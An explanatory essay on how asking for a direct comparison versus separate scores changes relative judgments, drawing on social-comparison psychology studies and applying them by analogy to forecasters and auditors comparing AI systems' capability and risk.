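# Direct and separate elicitation of relative judgments about AI capability and risk

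## Two ways to ask which system is ahead

A relative judgment about AI is a judgment that one system is more capable or more dangerous than another. Forecasters make such judgments when they estimate which company's model will lead next year. Auditors make them when they check a developer's claim that its model adds no risk beyond that of models competitors already sell. An evaluator can compare two systems directly or assess each one separately, and the two methods often give different answers.

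Take one evaluator and two systems, A and B. A client may ask "How capable is A compared with B?" and offer a scale that runs from "much less capable" through "about the same" to "much more capable". This is direct elicitation: the evaluator reports the comparison itself. Alternatively, the client may ask for a score for A and a score for B, each from 0 to 100, and then do the comparing by subtraction:

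separate comparison = score(A) − score(B)

In separate elicitation, the evaluator scores each system on its own, and the comparison is the difference between the scores. If A gets 80 and B gets 74, the difference is +6, a small lead for A. Psychologists have used both the direct and separate formats for decades to study how people compare themselves with others, and they call the separate format the indirect method. The two formats can give different results. The same evaluator may still answer the direct question with "much more capable". In a meta-analysis of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of people to rate themselves above their peers, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) found a larger effect in studies that used the direct method.

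The direct question also gives the two systems different roles. In "How capable is A compared with B?", A is the target, the system the question is about, and B is the referent, the system A is compared with. Reversing the question swaps the roles and should only flip the answer. Separate questions have no referent, because each system is the target of its own question.

### Three arrangements that look alike

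"Separate" elicitation can take two forms. One evaluator may see both systems and score each, or one panel may score A without seeing B while another panel scores B. Both forms use the same subtraction to compare the scores. The comparative question is a third arrangement, and it is easy to misapply a finding about one arrangement to another. In the psychologists' indirect method, the same person normally gives both ratings.

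The difference matters because scoring a system requires a standard of comparison. An evaluator who has just given A 80 can place B a little below it. Judges who see only one system have to supply their own standard, and two panels may supply different ones. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum demonstrated this in 1999 by asking some people how large the number 9 is and other people how large 221 is, on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, people rated 9 as larger.

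Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, reran the experiment and got the same result, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. When they replaced the numbered scale with an unnumbered slider, the order reversed. Over half of the people who judged 9 on the original scale had answered "9", apparently mistaking the response scale for the set of numbers under discussion, so the scale largely caused the famous result. The underlying concern still applied, though, because people using the slider rated 9 above 009 and −2 above 2 (2.37 against 1.58). Presumably they all knew that 2 is larger than −2, but a person who sees −2 has to think of a range that includes negative numbers, and −2 does not look so small in that range.

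Extending this to AI requires a small inference. Judges who see only a small open model may rate it against other small models, while judges who see only a frontier system may rate it against other frontier systems. The gap between their scores would then partly reflect the different standards they used.

### Finding bias without knowing the truth

There is no agreed measure of how capable an AI system is, which makes it hard to show that any single judgment of its capability is biased. Psychologists who study how people compare themselves with others have the same problem. Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, point out that researchers rarely measure where respondents truly stand, and so cannot call any one of them too optimistic. Bias is easier to detect in a group. If all the members compare themselves with the rest of the group, their direct answers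 should centre on "average", because those above and below it balance out. For the same reason, the differences between their separate ratings of themselves and of the others should centre on zero.

This holds only if the distribution has no strong skew. Suppose nine systems score 90 on a test and a tenth scores 10. The mean is 82, so nine of the ten developers can truthfully call their system better than average. Asking about the median avoids this problem, because no more than half of a group can be above its median.

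Contests allow a sharper check, because if ties are impossible, A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A must sum to 100%. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, give the example of two terrible basketball teams. If some people estimate one team's chance of winning and other people estimate its opponent's, the average answers may add up to less than 100%, because each team looks likely to lose when people are asked about it. With two strong teams, the total may exceed 100%. If ties are possible, a total below 100% may be consistent, since the remainder may be the chance of a tie, but a total above 100% is still an error. Forecasters can check for these errors by asking the question both ways.

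Windschitl and colleagues paired up students who did not know each other and had them compete in categories that ranged from hard (baroque music) to easy (fast food chains). Tiebreakers ensured exactly one winner per pair in each category, so the average chance of winning was 50% regardless of difficulty. But the students gave themselves better chances in the easy categories and worse chances in the hard ones, even though an easy category is just as easy for the opponent. Psychologists call this the shared-circumstance effect.

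A cruder test is to count how many people claim to be above average and to declare the group overconfident if the count passes one half. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that such data alone cannot show overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, explain why with a population of drivers. A third have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and their chances of an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first no driver knows his own type. After one period, 60% of them have had no accident, and each of these can update his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

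- chance of low skill: 1/9
- chance of medium skill: 1/3
- chance of high skill: 5/9

His expected accident risk is now 2/9, or about 22%, compared with 40% for the population. He and everyone else in the 60% should therefore rate themselves better than average, so a majority can do so without anyone having made a mistake.

The average of the stated probabilities, however, must match the true share. Drivers without an accident put their chance of being in the top third at 5/9, and drivers with one put it at zero, since highly skilled drivers never crash in this example. The average is 0.6 × 5/9, or one third. In the same way, people's stated chances of being in the top half must average one half. A weaker version of the test works with coarser data. If a fraction *x* of a group each put their chance of being in the top *y* at *q* or more, then *q* times *x* cannot exceed *y*. In a 1981 survey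 by Ola Svenson, 82.5% of the American drivers placed themselves in the top 30%. If each of them meant "at least a 50% chance", the product is 0.41, well above 0.30, and the group was overconfident. Benoît and colleagues call that reading plausible but by no means certain. Their own experiments, which used easy quizzes and bets for money, did find overconfidence of this kind.

Judgments of danger need similar care. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased estimates of one's own risk can produce a pattern that looks like optimism for purely statistical reasons.

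A single disagreement about AI systems is therefore weak evidence that anyone has judged badly. If two developers each give their own system a 70% chance of beating the other's, the chances add up to 140%, but both may have honest private evidence, like two drivers who have each gone a year without an accident. Across many such pairs, the estimates would have to average 50% if the developers were judging their evidence well. A single evaluator who gives A a 70% chance of beating B and B a 70% chance of beating A, on the same evidence, is being inconsistent in a way that private evidence can't explain.

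### The steps inside a comparison

These tests can show that something has gone wrong in a set of comparisons, but not where. To locate the fault, Chambers and Windschitl split a comparative judgment into three stages. In their example, a student judges how likely he is to catch a cold this term, compared with the average student.

The student first gathers information about how many colds he had last year, how often he meets people who are ill, and how other students compare on the same points. He then judges that he is very likely to catch a cold, because he had two last term and has a new job at a day care centre, and that the average student is somewhat likely to catch one. Finally, he forms the comparison and answers "slightly more likely than average". He may do this by comparing his two evaluations. He may also skip them and compare risk factors directly (he works with small children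 and most students do not), or start from his own level of risk and adjust it as he thinks about everyone else.

Each stage has its own standard of fairness. The student should search equally hard for evidence about both sides, judge both by the same criteria, and give both equal weight at the end. An evaluator of AI systems could plausibly fail at any stage. They might read ten test reports on A and one on B, mark A against last year's models and B against this year's, or assess both systems soundly but base the answer mostly on their assessment of A.

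In separate elicitation, the evaluator scores each system and the client subtracts one score from the other. Subtraction always weights the two scores equally, so it removes any fault that arises only when the evaluator combines them. It doesn't remove earlier faults. If the evaluator has read too little about B, for example, B's score is already affected. Chambers and Windschitl use this reasoning to explain a 1999 study by Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi, whose participants rated themselves no happier than their peers on separate scales but happier than their peers when asked directly. Since the separate ratings were level, the bias presumably entered when participants combined their two evaluations. This assumes that people answering the direct question begin by making the same evaluations they would report separately. Chambers and Windschitl leave open which format comes closer to what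 people actually believe.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Balanced answers are not necessarily good ones, so it helps to define accuracy in two ways. Mean-level accuracy is whether the judgments are, on average, neither too high nor too low. Discrimination accuracy is whether the higher judgments go to the cases that turn out higher.

Suppose system A faces rivals in four contests, winning the first two and losing the last two. One forecaster put A's chances at 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%. These forecasts average 85%, well above A's 50% win rate, so mean-level accuracy is poor. Discrimination is perfect, though, because every win got a higher forecast than every loss. Another forecaster said 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%. These forecasts average 50%, which matches A's win rate, but discrimination is the worst possible because every loss got a higher forecast than every win.

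The Brier score combines the two kinds of accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecaster with the right order scores 0.325 and the one with the right average scores 0.36. Both would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

A remedy for one kind of error may not reduce the other. Windschitl and colleagues had some students estimate both competitors' scores and then read a strongly worded warning not to neglect the opponent. In the trivia experiment, the correlation between how easy a category was and how confident the students were of winning it fell from 0.71 to 0.42, a clear gain in mean-level accuracy. The correlation between their stated chances and actual wins did not improve; it was 0.15 without the warning and 0.06 with it, a difference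 well within chance.

### From quiz contestants to AI developers

Experiments on students and trivia are relevant to AI mainly because of a difference in information. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, assume that people typically know more about themselves than about others. Similarly, a developer has internal test results and a history of failures for its own system, but often little more than published reports and public access for a rival's. This likeness is an inference, since the experiments tested people and not companies.

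In several experiments, participants did not judge themselves, which makes their position closer to that of an outside evaluator. Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008), in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, asked participants to imagine a trivia contest between a school acquaintance they knew well and a student they did not know. Participants expected the acquaintance to win the easy categories and lose the hard ones, and their predictions followed their estimates of the acquaintance's knowledge rather than the stranger's. Chambers and Windschitl also describe people betting more money on one randomly chosen person beating another when the quiz seemed easy. In another case they describe, people judged single songs, picked at random from a set of good songs, to be better than the rest of the set, which vanity cannot explain.

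The analogy may fail in several places. A developer has money at stake, so a lopsided comparison may come from motive as well as from information, and the experiments in which respondents don't compare themselves with anyone remove that motive by design. A developer may also understand a rival's system that has been on the market for months better than its own unfinished model. A quiz has a score and a winner, but a system can be ahead in programming and behind in biology, so "the chance that A is more capable" has no clear meaning until someone names the test. Finally, the group-level checks need many respondents or many contests, and only a handful of companies build frontier systems, so a client who wants to use those checks will have to ask each company for a long list of specific comparisons.

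## How large the gap between the two formats is

The format gap is the difference between someone's direct comparison and the one their separate judgments imply. Researchers can measure it by asking the same people both kinds of question. *When good = better than average* (Moore, 2007) describes a 2003 experiment in which Moore and Kim did this. Some participants took an easy ten-question trivia quiz (average score 87%) and others took a hard one (average score 15%). They rated how they expected to score relative to others, from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"). They also estimated their own score and other people's scores, and the researchers took the difference.

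In both formats, people who took the easy quiz placed themselves above the others, and people who took the hard quiz placed themselves below. Difficulty explained 20% of the variance in the direct answers and 8% of the variance in the separate comparisons. Variance explained is the share of the spread in the answers that goes with which quiz a person took. Without the shared-circumstance effect, that share would have been close to zero. If the two groups were the same size, their averages lay about 1.0 standard deviation apart in the direct format and 0.6 apart in the separate one. (One sentence in Moore's article has the two formats the wrong way round, but his figures leave no doubt about the order.)

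Moore got a similar result from 139 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Difficulty explained 29% of the variance in their direct ratings and 17% in their separate comparisons, or about 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations by the same conversion. The direct format added roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation in each experiment, but it no longer produced the larger effect when Moore asked for a percentile instead of a rating.

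### The average gap across many studies

The meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues, *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, covers far more people but gives a less controlled comparison of the formats. It pools 291 samples from 124 published articles, with 965,307 participants in all. To put the formats on one footing, Zell and colleagues used an effect size called dz:

- direct: dz = (average answer − midpoint of the scale) / standard deviation of the answers
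- separate: dz = average of (own rating − peer rating) / standard deviation of those differences

Suppose people rate themselves against their average peer on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "about the same". If the average answer is 4.9 and the standard deviation is 1, dz is 0.9. The overall estimate of dz was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.84. If answers follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.78 means about 78% of people place themselves above their average peer.

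The effect varied with the method. The last column below gives the estimates assuming severe publication bias, where journals strongly favour results in the expected direction.

| Method | Samples | dz | dz under severe publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating against the average peer | 120 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Separate ratings of self and average peer | 102 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Percentile rank | 45 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
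| Forced choice, above or below average | 7 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The remaining 17 samples used more than one method. Direct ratings exceeded separate ratings by 0.21, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Assuming a bell curve, about 82% of people place themselves above average in the direct format and 76% in the separate one. Publication bias doesn't appear to create the gap, which grows slightly to 0.27 under the harsh assumption. Percentile and forced-choice questions also involve direct comparison, but one gives a higher estimate than the separate format and the other gives a lower one. The 0.21 gap therefore applies to rating scales and not to every comparative question.

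The gap of 0.21 comes from comparing different studies, most of which used only one method, and those studies differed in other ways. The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), so if researchers who studied traits also tended to prefer direct ratings, some of the gap would come from the topic. The true effect also varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.54, more than twice the gap. A client therefore could not use 0.21 to correct any particular set of answers.

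Zell and colleagues also left out studies in which people compared themselves with specific individuals or compared somebody else with the average. Their estimate therefore describes people judging themselves against an average peer. An outsider comparing two named AI systems is judging neither themselves nor an average peer, so applying the estimate to that comparison would be a guess.

### Easy skills and hard skills

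Despite the name "better-than-average effect," people sometimes rate themselves as worse than average. Seven of the samples in the meta-analysis included both easy and hard abilities. In these samples, participants rated themselves well above average on the easy abilities (dz = 1.10) and below average on the hard ones (dz = −0.52).

Justin Kruger documented this reversal in 1999. He asked 37 students at Cornell University to give their percentile rank among their classmates on eight skills. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 756 people and kept 691 after applying exclusion rules they registered in advance. Of these, 240 judged Kruger's original skills, comparing themselves with other workers on the site. An unbiased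 group would average about 50, and the last column of the table gives the distance from 50 in standard deviations.

| Skill | Kruger 1999, average percentile | Replication, average percentile | Replication, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 | 1.18 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 | 0.69 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 | 0.54 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 | 0.61 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 | 0.11 |
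| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 | −0.33 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 | −0.65 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 | −0.32 |

The pattern held for every skill except telling jokes, where neither group differed reliably from 50. The error on hard skills was smaller in the replication, with chess, juggling and programming averaging about the 38th percentile instead of the 26th.

These percentiles are direct comparisons, but Korbmacher and colleagues also had participants separately rate their own skill and other people's skill from 1 to 10. On the original eight skills, participants placed themselves at the 53rd percentile on average, slightly above the middle. In the separate ratings, though, they rated themselves slightly lower than others, with averages of 6.04 and 6.22.

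The other participants judged easier or harder versions of the same skills, such as juggling two balls or four. The average percentile was 58.9 for the easy versions and 47.0 for the hard ones. Participants rated their own skill at 6.64 on average for the easy versions and 4.77 for the hard ones, and other people's skill at 6.59 and 5.06. They understood that four balls are harder for everyone, because their ratings of others fell by about four fifths as much as their ratings of themselves. Their average self-rating was almost equal to their average rating of others on the easy versions and 0.29 points lower on the hard ones.

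### Common events and rare events

Judgments of risk show the same two-way error, which depends on how common an event is, just as the error for skills depends on difficulty. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, gave 50 students at the University of Illinois a list of 28 events. Half were desirable and half undesirable, and each half included both common and rare events. For each event, the students first compared their own chances with those of the average person in their class. They then rated their own chances and the average person's chances on separate seven-point scales. Positive numbers in the table mean "more likely to happen to me".

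| Type of event | Example | Direct comparison | Separate ratings, self minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, desirable | Owning a home | +0.84 | +0.85 |
| Rare, desirable | Owning an island | −0.91 | +0.19 |
| Common, undesirable | Getting a speeding ticket | +0.26 | −0.32 |
| Rare, undesirable | Having a boating accident | −1.21 | −0.77 |

The two formats gave opposite results in two of the four rows. When asked directly, the students thought they were less likely than others to enjoy rare good fortune and more likely to suffer common misfortunes, both pessimistic judgments. Their separate ratings were optimistic in every row.

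Direct answers depended mostly on how common the event was, while separate ratings depended more on whether the students would want it to happen. Averaged over good and bad events, going from rare to common raised the direct comparison by 1.6 points and the separate one by 0.6. Going from undesirable to desirable raised the direct comparison by 0.4 points and the separate one by 1.1.

A skewed distribution could explain part of the rare-event result, since most students may truly face a below-average risk of a boating accident. Kruger and Burrus therefore ran a second study, with 101 students and 36 events, that used the median student as the comparison and collected the separate estimates as percentages. Students still rated common events as more likely to happen to them than to the median student, and rare events as less likely. The results went in the predicted direction for 35 of the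 36 events. Students were again pessimistic about common misfortunes when they made the comparison directly, but not in their separate estimates, which on average put their own chance of a common misfortune 1.2 percentage points below the median student's.

Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, found a clearer difference between the formats. They asked 63 students at the University of Iowa about 64 events, ranging from taking a hot shower on a cold day to going blind. A different group rated how frequent each event was. When students compared their chances directly with other people's, they rated their own relative chances higher for more frequent events, even after the researchers controlled for how desirable and controllable the events were. The gap between their separate ratings of themselves and others showed no reliable relation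 to frequency. The direct answers were optimistic for 18 events, pessimistic for 13 and close to neutral for 33.

In both formats, though, students thought they were better placed than others to obtain good things and avoid bad ones when the events were under personal control.

The evidence is also mixed on whether separate ratings vary with how common an event is. In Kruger and Burrus's first study they did, though much less than the direct comparisons. An earlier study by Paul Price and colleagues, which used only undesirable events, found that people rated their own risk further below other people's when the event was more common. Chambers and colleagues suggest that this came from a few events, such as divorce, that the participants had never experienced but knew to be common.

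### Rare harms from AI

The worst harms people fear from AI systems are rare, at least over a short period. Suppose an evaluator thinks systems A and B are both very unlikely, and equally unlikely, to help anyone build a biological weapon this year. If the results for life events carry over, an evaluator asked "How likely is A to do this, compared with B?" will tend to answer "less likely", because they are thinking mostly about how unlikely it is for A. Reversing the question would then make B look safer. This is an inference, since these experiments asked students about their own lives and not about software.

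The same reasoning predicts the opposite error for common faults. All current chatbots sometimes make up facts, so a direct question about made-up facts may make the target look worse than its rival. An evaluator could then report that A is safer than B on weapons but less reliable on facts, even though they would give the two systems identical scores on both.

The time period in the question may matter too. In another experiment, Chambers and colleagues asked 52 students to directly compare their risk of the same events over short or long periods, such as contracting a fatal disease within 5 or 50 years. On a scale from −4 to +4, the students rated their comparative risk of undesirable events at −1.21 for the short periods and −0.13 for the long ones. By analogy, the target system should look safer relative to the other system when the question is about an AI accident in the next month than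 when it is about the next twenty years, although the longer period raises the risk from both systems.

A developer judging its own system may not follow the target rule. When Chambers and colleagues made the average student the target, students still rated the average student as more likely than themselves to suffer undesirable events. The gap was 0.97 points for short periods and 0.70 for long ones. The students apparently still relied on their own low chances. A developer that knows its own system best might likewise judge it safer than a rival's, whichever system the question names first. An outside evaluator who knows both equally well would have no better-known system to rely on, so the wording should matter more.

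Members of the public make this kind of comparison when a survey asks whether AI is more likely to take their job or other people's. The event studies suggest that respondents who think such job losses are rare will call themselves safer than most. As the losses start to seem common, more respondents may call themselves unusually exposed, even if they have learned nothing new about their own jobs. Asking separately how likely they and the average worker are to lose their jobs should reduce this effect, though it might not reduce wishful thinking.

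Drivers in both Kruger's study and the replication placed themselves at about the 65th percentile on average. If people also overrate how safely they drive, many would judge a self-driving car that is slightly safer than the average driver to be less safe than themselves. Rating the car and their own driving separately would not fix this, because they would still overrate themselves.

### When separate ratings show no bias, or the opposite one

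The studies described so far mostly concern people judging themselves, but other researchers have asked people to compare a randomly chosen item with the rest of its group. In a 2002 study by Eilath Giladi and Yechiel Klar, participants smelled six pleasant soaps or six unpleasant ones, then compared one chosen at random with the others. They tended to judge it better than the rest when the soaps were pleasant and worse when they were unpleasant.

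*Direct-Comparison Judgments* (Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan, 2008) reviewed this kind of experiment and found no fixed relation between the formats. Some studies found the same bias in separate ratings as in direct comparisons. Most found no bias in the separate ratings, and a few found the opposite bias, with people rating the group above the single item.

The two formats agreed in one of their own experiments. Forty students saw pictures of attractive hotel rooms, holiday destinations and sofas in sets of five, with one item shown apart from the other four. The researchers varied which item stood alone, so an unbiased group should have shown no preference on average. On a scale from −3 to +3, where negative numbers favour the foursome, the average direct comparison was −0.54. The difference between the separate ratings was −0.65. When the students had to choose between the single item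 and a random one from the foursome, they also picked the one from the foursome 85% of the time.

In a third experiment, with another forty students, all five items appeared in one row with an X above the target. The direct comparison averaged −0.35 and the separate one −0.74, so the separate format showed the larger bias. Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan attribute the unusual direction of the direct answers to their participants knowing from the start which item was the target, whereas Giladi and Klar's participants smelled every soap before learning which one to judge.

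The bias in the separate ratings needs a different explanation, and the researchers offer two. Participants may have thought mainly of the best items when rating the foursome, or the number of attractive items may have raised their opinion of the whole group. Either could affect an auditor who scores a new AI model for danger and then gives a single score to all the models that competitors already sell. If the auditor thinks mainly of the most dangerous competing model, the group's score will be too high, and subtracting it from the new model's score will make the new model look safer than it is. This too is an inference from judgments about furniture and holidays, but it gives a reason to score each competing model individually.

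## The view that direct comparison gives the target too much weight

A person can give two things equal ratings and still say, in a direct comparison, that one is better. A leading explanation, called differential weighting, is that people answer a comparative question mostly by reporting what they think of the target, and give too little weight to their opinion of the referent. Someone asked "How well do you drive compared with your peers?" would largely answer the simpler question "How well do you drive?"

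The consequences are easy to work out. Measure each score from the middle of its scale, so that a positive score is good and a negative one is bad, and let *w* be the weight of the referent:

direct comparison = score(target) − *w* × score(referent)

If *w* is 1, the direct answer equals the separate comparison. Suppose instead that *w* is 0.4 and an evaluator gives systems A and B the same score. If both do well on a task and score +2, the direct answer is 2 − (0.4 × 2) = +1.2, which favours the target. If both do badly and score −2, the direct answer is −1.2. Neglecting the referent therefore makes the target look better than its equal when both are strong and worse when both are weak, as happened with easy and hard skills.

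Chambers and Windschitl sort the possible reasons for unequal weights into three kinds. Under egocentrism, people give themselves extra weight wherever they appear in the question, because they know more about themselves and recall that knowledge more easily. Under focalism, people give extra weight to whatever the question names as its target. Under the single-case account, which Chambers and Windschitl call the generalized-group account, people give more weight to one person or thing than to a group or an average, because a single case is easier to picture and to judge with confidence.

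In the usual question, "How do you compare with the average student?", the target is both the self and a single person being compared with a group. Researchers therefore have to change the question to tell all of these explanations apart.

### Help and hindrance shared by everyone

In *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003) report six experiments on the shared-circumstance effect. Every competitor in these experiments got the same advantage or handicap, which may suit one competitor better than another but can't change the average chance of winning.

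In one experiment, 46 students imagined a sociology course in which the top 15% of the class would get an A and the next 34% a B. Some read that the professor had fallen behind and cancelled the review sessions before the final exam. Others read that the professor had dropped a unit and would use the time for extra review. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their chance of a B or better at 4.4 on average after the bad news and 5.6 after the good news, although the news applied to the whole class.

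Another 89 students judged how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a course. Seventy thought that a graduate-level exam would hurt their chances, 17 expected no effect and only two thought it would help. In another event, the instructor adds ten points to everyone's final score, which plainly changes nobody's rank. Forty-two students correctly said this would make no difference, but 45 said it would help them. Of those 42, 29 still expected the graduate-level exam to hurt their chances.

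The effect was larger in a real contest. Fifty students learned they were about to play a trivia game against one opponent, and estimated their chances in 30 categories. Those who answered in percentages gave themselves an average chance of 63% in the easy categories and 19% in the hard ones. All 50 were more confident about the easy categories. A wish to feel superior can't explain this by itself, because the students were much too pessimistic about half the categories.

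The poker experiment measured bets instead of stated chances. Ninety-seven students played five-card draw for chips in small groups. In half of the hands, ten of the 52 cards were wild, meaning a player could count them as any card. Players bet 23% to 29% more in those hands. They bet more even in the opening round, before anyone had looked at their cards, when every player was equally likely to hold a wild card. They had apparently thought more about how wild cards would help them than about how they would help the other players.

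In a later trivia experiment, the students expected their opponent to struggle with the hard categories too, but this had little influence on their predictions of who would win. They rated their own knowledge at 2.1 out of 7 for the hard categories and 4.9 for the easy ones, and their opponent's at 2.5 and 5.0.

The fifth experiment varied how well people knew their opponent. Fifty-four students imagined playing the trivia game against either a stranger or a friend. Their average stated chance of winning rose from 31% in the hard categories to 62% in the easy ones against a stranger, but only from 45% to 56% against a friend. Knowing the opponent better shrank the effect by about two thirds. People may have good reason to give less weight to a guess about a stranger, so unequal weights are not necessarily a mistake.

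Moore and Small report that difficulty explained 14% of the variance in this experiment's direct judgments (an eta squared of 0.14) but only 1% of the variance in the difference between the separate judgments. We would expect this pattern if people rated both sides fairly but neglected one of them when comparing.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears because the direct question was about the chance of winning, while the separate questions were about knowledge of the category. In their own quiz experiment, Moore and Small asked about test scores in both formats, and the two effects were almost equal, at 14% and 13% of the variance.

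### Turning the question round

When students estimate their own chance of winning, egocentrism and focalism both lead them to give more weight to information about themselves. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms separated the two effects by asking half of 160 students for their own chances in each trivia category and the other half for their opponent's chances.

If only focalism affected these judgments, students judging the opponent would think mainly about the opponent. They would expect the opponent to do well in easy categories and badly in hard ones, just as they did for themselves. If only egocentrism affected them, students would still think about themselves. They would think the opponent likely to lose the easy categories ("I know this") and win the hard ones ("I know nothing about this"), so the effect would be as large as before but reversed.

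| Question | Hard categories | Easy categories | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chance of winning | 24.8% | 55.0% | +30.2 points |
| Opponent's chance of winning | 57.0% | 47.9% | −9.1 points |

The effect reversed, so egocentrism was present, but it was less than a third as large, as one would expect if focalism was working in the opposite direction. If the two influences simply add together, egocentrism plus focalism comes to 30.2 points in the top row, and focalism minus egocentrism comes to −9.1 in the bottom row. That would mean egocentrism contributed roughly 20 points and focalism roughly 11. The two may not add in this way, but egocentrism was clearly the stronger influence here.

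In the hard categories, the average answers to the two questions added up to only 82%, although they should have totaled 100% because one of the two players had to win. Students who judged themselves expected to lose, but students who judged the opponent gave the opponent only a slight advantage.

The students also explained two of their estimates in writing, and coders counted the words that referred to the student or to the opponent. The student accounted for 91% of these references when the question was about the student's own chances, and 80% when it was about the opponent's. Changing the target drew some attention to the opponent, but students still wrote mostly about themselves.

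### One item against a group

In some experiments, people make comparisons that don't involve themselves. Chambers and Windschitl describe a 1996 study by Klar and colleagues in which nursing students judged how likely a randomly chosen nursing student was to suffer various misfortunes, compared with the others in the group. They thought the chosen student was less likely than the others to get divorced, for example, even though a random member of a group is, on average, no safer than the rest. Self-flattery cannot explain this, since the students were not judging themselves and had no stake in a classmate picked at random.

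Klar and Giladi found in 1997 that Israeli students rated a randomly chosen member of the Palestinian organisation Hamas as more dislikable than its other members. The students knew almost nothing about him as an individual. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply felt more warmly towards a person than towards a group, because a single member should then be rated more favourably even in a group that people dislike.

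Participants in Giladi and Klar's 2002 experiments with songs and soaps showed the same pattern, judging a randomly picked item to be better than the rest of a good set and worse than the rest of a bad one. Vanity cannot explain these results, because participants were not judging themselves. The result for bad sets also rules out a general tendency to rate single objects favourably.

Giladi and Klar attribute these results to people confusing two standards. Participants are asked to judge a soap against a local standard, the other five soaps on the table. But they also have a general standard, based on all the soaps they have ever smelled, and they use a compromise between the two. Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan give the example of a person comparing Seattle with Boston and Miami, who may mostly consider whether Seattle is attractive compared with cities in general.

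Suppose, using invented numbers, that all six pleasant soaps deserve 8 out of 10 and soaps in general deserve 5. A fair comparison of the chosen soap with the other five gives 8 − 8, or zero. If the general standard pulls the person's benchmark down from 8 to 7, the chosen soap seems one point better than the rest. If all six soaps deserve 2, the general standard pulls the benchmark up, perhaps to 3, and the chosen soap seems one point worse. Separate ratings avoid this problem to the extent that people judge the chosen soap and the other five against the same general standard, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels out that standard.

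People can also give a group less weight because it is hard to think about. Chambers and Windschitl cite experiments by Mark Alicke and colleagues in which people compared themselves either with "the average college student" or with one randomly chosen student they did not know. The bias was larger when people compared themselves with the average student.

Support theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a way to put the same idea in terms of probability. The judged chance that A will win depends on how much evidence a person sees for A and for everyone else:

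judged chance of A = support(A) / (support(A) + support(all rivals))

If A is one of several competitors and all of them become twice as strong, A's chance of winning should stay the same. But people assess the evidence for a named competitor more fully than the evidence for several rivals lumped together. They may therefore give A full credit for its improvement and the rivals only part of theirs, which would raise their estimate of A's chance. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms point out that this cannot explain their trivia results, because each student faced a single opponent and the theory, in its original form, treats the two sides of such a contest equally.

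The single-case account has another difficulty. In the experiments with pictures of hotel rooms, holiday destinations and sofas, students preferred the other four items to the single one. They still did when Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan named the single item as the target in the question, which should have added the effect of focalism.

The result changed when the researchers delayed the choice of target. They showed 87 students five pictures for at least 12 seconds and only then marked one of them with an X. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour the marked item, direct comparisons averaged +0.22 for attractive items and −0.27 for plainer ones. When the same students rated the attractive items separately, they still favoured the other four, by 0.69 points. The two formats therefore gave opposite results for attractive items, even though the students had seen the same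 pictures for both.

The researchers suspected that people give most weight to whatever they looked at last, so they covered the pictures with boxes that students had to click to open. When the X appeared late, students viewed the marked item last 63% of the time, compared with 43% when the X appeared at the start. In another experiment, the researchers controlled which items students saw last. Students who saw the target last rated attractive targets 0.38 points above the other items, while those who saw the other four items last showed no preference (−0.04).

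These experiments are good evidence that attention affects the weights, because the researchers controlled attention themselves. They also narrow the single-case account, since being one item compared with four was not enough to raise an item's rating. Giladi and Klar's general standard can't fully explain the bias either, because students had the same general idea of a nice sofa in every version, yet the direction of the bias depended on when they learned which sofa to judge.

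### Path analysis and the class average

Much of the other evidence for differential weighting comes from path analysis, which here means a regression. Researchers collect a rating of the target, a rating of the referent and a direct comparison, then calculate how well each rating predicts the comparison when the other is held constant. In Klar and Giladi's 1999 study using this approach, students who rated their own happiness highly tended to call themselves happier than their peers. Students' ratings of their peers' happiness were largely unrelated to the comparison. Kruger found the same pattern for skills, and both results seemed to show that people ignore the referent.

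Moore and Small object that such a result can appear even when everyone compares perfectly. They imagine a class whose members all know their own height and the class average. Suppose five members are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 centimetres tall. The average is 170, so they correctly place themselves at −10, −5, 0, +5 and +10. Their own heights predict these comparisons perfectly. The regression gives the average no weight, even though each of them subtracted it in full, because all five gave the same figure for it and a constant can't explain differences between people.

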